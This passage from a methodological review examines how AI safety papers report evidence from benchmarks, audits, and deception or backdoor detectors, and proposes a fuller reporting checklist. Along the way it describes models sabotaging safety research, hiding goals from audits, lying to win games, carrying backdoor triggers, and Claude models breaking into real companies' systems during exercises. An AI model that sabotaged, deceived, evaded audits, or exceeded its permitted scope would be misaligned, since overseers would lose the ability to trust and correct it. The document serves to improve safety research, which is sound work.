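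A clean result on AdvBench can be strong evidence despite the test's low power, because clean results are rare. A model with the acceptable rate of 0.5% would answer all 520 prompts without a harmful response only 7% of the time. A laboratory can claim the factor of 14 if its result is clean, but it should not plan on getting a clean result.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumptions. The eight suites also measure different things. For example, XSTest's 250 harmless prompts test for needless refusals, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. The power figures depend only on the number of items in each suite, not on their quality.

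A more serious limit is that a clean result applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur found that benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

### How the prior and the alternative change the answer

The factor of 14 depends on defining "acceptable" as half the elevated rate. If acceptable means no harm at all, the same 520 clean prompts divide the odds by 186. If it means a rate of 0.9%, compared with an elevated rate of 1%, they divide the odds by only 1.7. Readers can't interpret a likelihood ratio unless the paper states both hypotheses, and researchers who choose the hypotheses after seeing the result can make the evidence look strong or weak.

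The prior odds determine how much evidence is enough. Kaur derives the requirement from the costs of the two possible mistakes. If deploying an unsafe model is L times as costly as an unnecessary delay, deployment makes sense only when the odds of elevated risk are at most 1/L. The likelihood ratio therefore has to be at most

1 / (L × prior odds)

With L at 100 and even prior odds, the evidence has to cut the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 9,204 at 0.1%. At the 1% rate, a sceptic who starts at ten to one in favour of elevated risk needs 1,372 clean prompts, and an optimist who starts at one to ten needs 458. A tenfold change in the prior odds therefore changes the requirement by about 457 prompts, while a tenfold drop in the harm rate multiplies it by about ten. In this calculation, disagreement about how common the harm would be matters more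 than disagreement about how likely the model is to be unsafe.

### Positive controls

A good audit can provide much more evidence than a benchmark, because skilled testers do more than work through a list of prompts. If D is the probability that an audit exposes a bad model and F the probability that it wrongly flags an acceptable one, a clean audit multiplies the odds that the model is bad by (1 − D)/(1 − F). In Kaur's hypothetical example, D is 90% and F is 10%, so one clean audit divides the odds by nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if F were 85%, five independent clean audits would divide the odds by less than eight, because each audit would flag acceptable models almost as often as bad ones.

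To measure D, auditors need a *positive control*, a model known to have the problem. Model organisms can serve as positive controls. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares them to mice with induced diseases. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their audits detect them.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a clean audit without a known example of sabotage. Souly and colleagues gave four models from Anthropic and OpenAI opportunities to sabotage safety research, and used another model as a grader to flag suspicious transcripts. Every flagged transcript that people reviewed was a false alarm. The grader was hard to tune because there were no confirmed cases of sabotage to tune it on, and reviewing flagged transcripts can't reveal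 sabotage that it missed. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might not catch a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of escaping detection. The two models they questioned most closely could tell the sabotage scenarios from real use when asked.

The Anthropic audit that caught all three saboteurs and cleared both benign models had very few positive controls. By the exact interval, D could be as low as 29%. At that value, a clean result would divide the odds of sabotage by only 1.4, even if the audit never accused a benign model. With uniform priors on D and F, it would divide them by 3.75. For the interval's lower bound on D to give a factor of ten, again assuming no false accusations, the audit would have to catch 36 out of 36 independently built saboteurs.

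Those controls were also easy to detect. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to evade the audit, so they call them "overt". The auditor was more than 97% confident about each saboteur after finding transcripts with explicit sabotage. A model that disguised sabotage as honest mistakes would leave no such transcripts, so the audit's D for such a model is unknown and probably lower.

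The result also depends on the choice of benign models. The automated agent's overall scores separated only one saboteur from the benign models in the game, which were unusually erratic. Treutlein and colleagues write that the agent would have succeeded on its own if the saboteurs had been compared with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved much less.

People can agree on what an audit found and still disagree about D. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR agreed that Anthropic's assessment had found no evidence of dangerous hidden goals in Claude Opus 4.6. But it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. METR also objected that Anthropic had never specified how much or what kind of misbehaviour would indicate such goals. Without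 that, nobody can work out how probable the clean result would have been if the goals existed. METR still judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

An audit's D can be close to zero even for a problem that is easy to trigger. Several Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises, after a configuration error left them connected to the internet. Anthropic wrote afterwards that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested an exercise that gave conflicting evidence about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. When researchers later built a simulated one, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. At that rate, three runs would have had a 99%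 chance of exposing the behaviour, but only if the audit had included that situation.

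## How safety papers report results and what a full report contains

A reader can do most of the calculations so far with only a few counts: how many cases there were of each kind, how many the detector flagged, and how many scenarios or models they came from. Three reviews suggest that papers often leave out counts, intervals or both, although none of them is specifically about detectors.

### Three reviews of reporting practice

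In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They searched for articles with "benchmark" and either "language model" or "LLM" in the title or abstract, screened the 2,189 matches with GPT-4o mini, and divided the remaining 522 among 29 expert reviewers, who kept 445.

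The 16% figure is rough. Most articles had one main reviewer, and when a second reviewer recoded 46 of them, agreement averaged 0.524 over 30 questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing on about 76% of articles. The 16% also covers a broad category, so the share of benchmarks with a proper confidence interval may be lower. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks measured alignment, so the figure describes language-model research in general.

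In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, with one author coding them and a second checking every entry. They found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on binary outcomes, such as the share of attacks that succeed. This total includes dozens that they coded as only partly binary. Yu and colleagues object that a pass rate treats a mild failure and a catastrophic one alike. However, a pass rate makes it easy to calculate a confidence interval if the number of independent prompts is known.

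Yu and colleagues' table also records whether each of the 210 benchmarks identifies sources of uncertainty. Of these, 198 (94%) do, five do partly and seven don't. This is a much weaker test than requiring a confidence interval, since a benchmark can pass with a disclaimer. Yu and colleagues write that safety benchmarks typically give point estimates without confidence intervals, but their table doesn't record intervals, so the share that report one is unknown. AIR 2024, which they examine in more detail, measures how well its AI judge agrees with humans but gives refusal rates without intervals.

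The reviewers' own work shows how a percentage can hide a small sample. Bean and colleagues checked their automated screening on 50 articles and report that it found 89% of the relevant ones. Their other figures imply that it found eight of nine, for which the exact interval is 52% to 99.7%. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark on teenagers' mental health and report that their AI judge agreed with an expert on 77% of 30 items. That is 23 items, with an interval of 58% to 90%.

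In July 2026, Kaur published a preliminary review of nine public documents in which AI companies describe their safety testing. Only one result in the nine documents included an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate, and none of the documents gave the information about correlated cases needed to interpret such a rate. Kaur leaves the full audit to a separate paper.

Exact counts can still be ambiguous. The 2023 model card for Claude 2, described earlier, gives four harmful cases among 328 prompts but not the number of harmful responses, which readers would need to calculate both rates.

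### Twelve studies compared

The reviews can't show what happens in papers about detectors, so it helps to compare some directly. Eight of the twelve studies in the table below are familiar from earlier sections. The other four are new:

- Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked language models how likely each of their own answers was to be true, and used a low rating as a sign of deception.
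- DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, had 38 models play a game in which lying was the easiest way to win. They then checked whether internal features labelled "deception" became active when a model lied.
- Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a trusted model to imitate a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. Prompts on which the two models still differ may be close to a hidden trigger.
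- Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often AI agents refuse a harmful request in words while carrying it out with a tool. Theirs is a test of behaviour rather than of a detector, but it raises the same reporting questions.

The selection favours studies that illustrate a particular problem, so it can't show how common any practice is. Intervals marked "published" come from the paper, and those marked "calculated" were worked out from the paper's numbers.

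| Study | Independent unit | Positives | Negatives | Result | 95% interval | Perfect scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bajwa and Poesio | scenario | 27 | 27 | AUROC 0.992 | published: 0.97 to 1.00 | 1.000 on another test, with interval 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Pandey | question | 100 | 100 | AUROC 0.83 | published, Hanley-McNeil: 0.77 to 0.89 | none |
| Asad and colleagues | scenario | about 73 to 171 | about 129 to 261 | AUROC up to 0.89 without an instruction to lie | calculated, Hanley-McNeil on logit scale: 0.83 to 0.93 at the widest | highest AUROC 0.99 |
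| Rosenblat and colleagues | book | 19 | 5 | AUROC 0.82 | published, bootstrap over books: 0.60 to 0.96 | none |
| Khilar | trigger design or clean model | 4 | 6 | all detected, no false alarms | calculated, exact: 40% to 100% and 0% to 46% | 50 of 50 models, from 4 designs |
| Ge and colleagues | model | 96 | 96 | no false alarms | calculated, exact: 0% to 3.8% | AUROC 1.000 without an interval |
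| Haselhorst and colleagues | suspect model | 12 | 0 | ranking of prompts | published: spread of 20,000 random rankings | – |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | behaviour | 14 | 0 | found in 35.5% of runs | calculated, assuming ρ = 0.3: 20% to 51% | – |
| Treutlein and colleagues | model | 3 | 2 | all five identified | calculated, exact: 29% to 100% and 0% to 84% | five correct judgements |
| Taylor and colleagues | model | 10 in both classes | – | games won or lost | none, because ten models are too few | – |
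| DeLeeuw and colleagues | model | 38 | – | all lied at least once | calculated, exact: 91% to 100% | 38 of 38 |
| Cartagena and Teixeira | scenario | 42 harmful | 12 harmless | rate of forbidden tool calls | published, exact, but on pooled repeats | rule checker "100%" on 779 tests |

Where the table gives two intervals, the first is for the detection rate and the second is for the false-alarm rate. The class sizes for Asad and colleagues come from the deception rates they report for two models on two benchmarks. The interval assumes that the 0.89 is for one of those four model-benchmark pairs.

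### Too few trials for error bars

DeLeeuw and colleagues ran between two and 30 trials for each model in their chart. They left out error bars because of "insufficient trials for meaningful confidence intervals". But an exact confidence interval can be calculated for any number of trials. Without error bars, a model that lied in two trials out of two would look the same on the chart as one that lied in 30 out of 30, though the 95% interval for the rate of lying is 16% to 100% for the first and 88% to 100% for the second.

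The headline result that all 38 models lied at least once is also hard to interpret when the number of trials varies. A model that lies 10% of the time has a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials, but only a 19% chance in two trials. The calculated interval of 91% to 100% therefore doesn't describe a well-defined rate. It also treats the models as independent, although many come from the same few families.

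To their credit, DeLeeuw and colleagues state the range of sample sizes and disclose which trials they lost. For example, they lost eight of ten trials with one model when an account closed, and they left that model out of the chart. Readers can tell from the caption how limited the data are.

A project outside safety research dealt with small samples better. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that trains small models on rules of arithmetic and tests them on 24 sums held out of training. The software reports an exact confidence interval for every success rate, even though Marques, Cesar and colleagues expect the intervals to be wide. For 24 successes out of 24, the interval would be 86% to 100%. It would reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of sums, not the variation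 between training runs.

### Exact intervals on the wrong sample size

Cartagena and Teixeira also use exact intervals, and they account for all 18,144 rows they collected. They removed 648 duplicates and 76 errors and analysed the remaining 17,420. Few safety papers make it this easy to check what happened to each case.

The weakness is the sample size used in the formula. The plan was to run 756 rows of harmful requests for each model and system prompt, made up of 42 scenarios with 18 variants and repeats each. If a model made forbidden calls in half of the 756 rows, the exact interval would be about 46% to 54%. Counting each scenario only once would widen it to about 34% to 66%. The right width depends on how similarly a model behaves across the 18 versions of a scenario. This problem affects comparisons between system prompts less, because the same scenarios appear under each prompt.

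They also report that the rules for recognising a forbidden call passed 779 unit tests "with 100% precision and recall". Developers write unit tests to check that code does what they intended, and they normally fix the code until every test passes. The 779 tests are not a random sample of tool calls, so the formula's lower limit, which would be above 99%, would not apply to new calls.

### Perfect scores and vanishing classes

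Bajwa and Poesio's best deception probe scored 1.000 on about 122 held-out transcripts, and they report an interval of 1.00 to 1.00. With about 61 transcripts in each class, the lower bound from separate pairs is 0.95, if the transcripts are independent. That is still a strong result, so reporting the bound would have weakened their claim only slightly.

Ge and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.000 for their scanner on four versions of one backdoor attack, without a confidence interval. The size of the test behind each score is hard to establish, partly because they use "AUC" both for the score the scanner gives a single model, based on 200 images, and for how well the scanner separates backdoored models from clean ones. Readers need to know which meaning applies before they can put a bound on a 1.000.

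Ge and colleagues report that their scanner had an overall detection rate of 0.973 on 96 backdoored models, but no whole number of models gives that figure: 93 would be 0.969 and 94 would be 0.979. It isn't the average of the eight rates in their table either, which is 0.977. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion, but readers can't resolve it without the counts. Ge and colleagues also report that an older method detected every model with the kind of backdoor on which the scanner scored perfectly, and they conclude that the attack is easy to detect.

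A large test can also contain a very small class. Asad and colleagues told three models to give false answers in 100 scenarios from one benchmark, using three wordings of the instruction. Most answers were deceptive, so there were few honest ones to compare them with. Under the plainest wording, 89%, 93% and 99% of answers were deceptive, which leaves about 11, 7 and 1 honest answers. A perfect AUROC on 89 deceptive and 11 honest answers would have a lower bound of only 0.76.

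Researchers can guard against this by setting a minimum class size and leaving the entry blank when a class is smaller, as Bajwa and Poesio did for detection rates at low false-alarm rates. With a minimum of ten cases per class, an AUROC would be reported for only four of the nine combinations of model and instruction. In one combination every answer was deceptive, so the AUROC is undefined. A minimum of ten prevents the worst cases, but results can still be imprecise, as in the running example, which has ten cases per class.

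In another experiment, Asad and colleagues chose which models to include before looking at the scores they were studying. They wanted models with a backdoor that makes them answer falsely, so they required at least 90% accuracy without the trigger and at most 60% with it. Six of twelve combinations of model and trigger met these criteria. Because they made the selection first, they couldn't drop a model for having unfavorable scores.

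### Comparisons with chance

Haselhorst and colleagues rank 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they look, then measure how close to the top the relevant groups are. For one backdoor, which reacts to Harry Potter fans, the ranking scored 0.78 out of 1, while random rankings averaged 0.18 and rarely scored far from that. This is convincing evidence that the method beats chance on that model.

The random rankings don't show how much the 0.78 would change with other prompts or another backdoor, and only three of the 518 groups were relevant to this backdoor. All twelve suspect models had a known or suspected hidden behaviour, so the ranking scores can't show how often the method would raise suspicion about a clean model.

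### What a full report contains

STARD 2015 is a medical checklist of 30 items for reporting studies of diagnostic tests. Most of the items also apply to detectors if "patient" is replaced with "case". Papers that follow the checklist report how many people with and without the disease tested positive and negative, so that readers can calculate almost any other measure from those four counts. They also report how severe the disease was in those who had it and which other conditions the rest had. In the sepsis study described earlier, listing those other conditions would show that the comparison group consisted of healthy volunteers.

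Kaur's 22-field template covers red-team evaluations that find no harm. It adds details that doctors usually don't need but language model testers do, such as the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between them. It also includes how often the procedure detects a model known to be dangerous and how often it wrongly flags an acceptable one.

Combining the two for a test of a detector gives roughly this list:

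| What to report | What a reader can learn from it | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the researchers found or wrote the cases, and what kinds each class contains | Whether the negatives are too easy | STARD |
| Who labelled the cases, by what rule, and whether they saw the detector's scores | How far to trust the labels | STARD |
| The independent unit, and how many cases come from each one | The real sample size | Kaur |
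| The threshold, and when and on which data the researchers set it | Whether the rates are too optimistic | STARD |
| The planned number of cases and the reason for it | Whether a null result means anything | both |
| Cases that are missing, excluded or impossible to score | Whether the remaining cases are a biased selection | STARD |
| The number of cases flagged and not flagged in each class | Every rate and its interval | both |
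| An interval for each main result, and the method | How precise the result is | both |
| The claim that the result supports, and for which kind of cases | Where the result stops applying | both |

Neither list includes how many layers, prompts and random seeds the researchers tried before choosing one detector. A paper about a probe should report this too, because the best of 40 useless probes can score well on a small test by chance.

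Kaur writes that laboratories already hold all the data that the template requires, which seems too optimistic. One field asks for the distance between the test prompts and each kind of prompt in real use, including real attacks, but Kaur says elsewhere that no large public collection of real attacks seems to exist. Kaur also admits that the rate of false alarms on acceptable models is hard to measure. These fields matter when a company cites a clean result as a reason to release a model, but a paper that introduces a new probe can omit them.

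In a small study, publishing every case's score takes less work than filling in any template. Twenty scores fit in a short table, and readers can use them to compute an AUROC with any kind of interval, try other thresholds, or pool the study with others. The table should also show which scenario each transcript came from.

### "100% accuracy, AUROC 1.0", rewritten

In the running example, the researchers could have summed up their result as "100% accuracy, AUROC 1.0". A full report needs details that the example hasn't given, so the ones below are made up. They fit a careful study in which every transcript comes from its own scenario.

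> We tested one probe, trained once, on 20 transcripts from 20 separately written scenarios. In ten, we instructed the model to deceive the user, and in the other ten it answered honestly. We chose the probe's layer by cross-validation on the training data and fixed the threshold at 0.5 before scoring any test transcript. Two people labelled the transcripts without seeing the scores and agreed on all 20. We excluded none. The probe flagged 10 of 10 deceptive transcripts (exact 95% interval 69% to 100%) and 0 of 10 honest ones (0% to 31%). The lowest score for a deceptive transcript was 0.71 and the highest for an honest one was 0.38, so the AUROC was 1.0. The usual methods give no meaningful interval for a perfect AUROC. Pairing each deceptive transcript with a different honest one gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.74. If the scores were unrelated to deception, we would expect a separation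 like this about five times in a million. We wrote as many scenarios as we could, but they are too few to estimate the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate. The honest transcripts contain no jokes, fiction or role-play. Every deceptive transcript follows an instruction to deceive, so the probe may be detecting the instruction. We have not tested it on deception without such an instruction.

The new version leaves out accuracy because that figure would apply only to traffic in which half of all transcripts are deceptive. Including it would make the result look better, since the exact lower limit for 20 correct verdicts out of 20 is 83%, higher than the 69%.

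If the transcripts in each class had been paraphrases of just two scenarios, researchers with the same perfect results would have to write a much weaker paragraph and report the far wider limits worked out earlier for that case. They could fairly say that the probe worked on all four scenarios, but not much more.

An abstract is too short for a full report, but it can still include the number of cases and a lower bound: "The probe separated ten deceptive transcripts from ten honest ones (AUROC 1.0, 95% lower bound 0.74)."

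### The case for lighter reporting

Not every study needs the full list. Researchers often run a quick test to decide whether an idea deserves a full study, and they would try fewer ideas if every quick test needed a planned sample size and a second labeller. Bean and colleagues accept that confidence intervals may sometimes be "prohibitively expensive" and suggest that authors explain which checklist items they skipped. Yu and colleagues worry that demanding standards could widen the gap between well-funded groups and others. DeLeeuw and colleagues, for example, are independent researchers who describe their resources as limited and their findings as preliminary.

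The cost of reporting an interval depends on the kind of uncertainty it covers. Measuring how much a result varies between training runs requires training again, which can be expensive. An interval for the choice of test cases can be computed from the counts with one line of code, and Yu and colleagues put reporting intervals in their lowest category of effort. Cost is therefore a good reason to leave out repeated training runs, but a poor reason to leave out the number of cases.

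Calling a study exploratory also doesn't control how people use it. *The Secret Agenda* calls its findings preliminary in the abstract, but its subtitle ends with "Our Current Safety Tools Are Blind". A reader who sees only the title gets a much stronger claim than 2 to 30 trials per model can support.

Another argument for lighter reporting is that an interval can make a rough result look more rigorous than it is. This is right in one common situation, when researchers try a dozen probes, keep the best one and choose its threshold afterwards. An ordinary interval for that probe would be too optimistic, and printing it could mislead readers more than leaving it out. An honest short report would give the counts and describe the selection instead: "In a first look, the best of 12 probes separated ten deceptive transcripts from ten honest ones, each from a different scenario. We chose the probe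 and the threshold after seeing these scores." From those two sentences, readers can see that the next step is a test on new transcripts.
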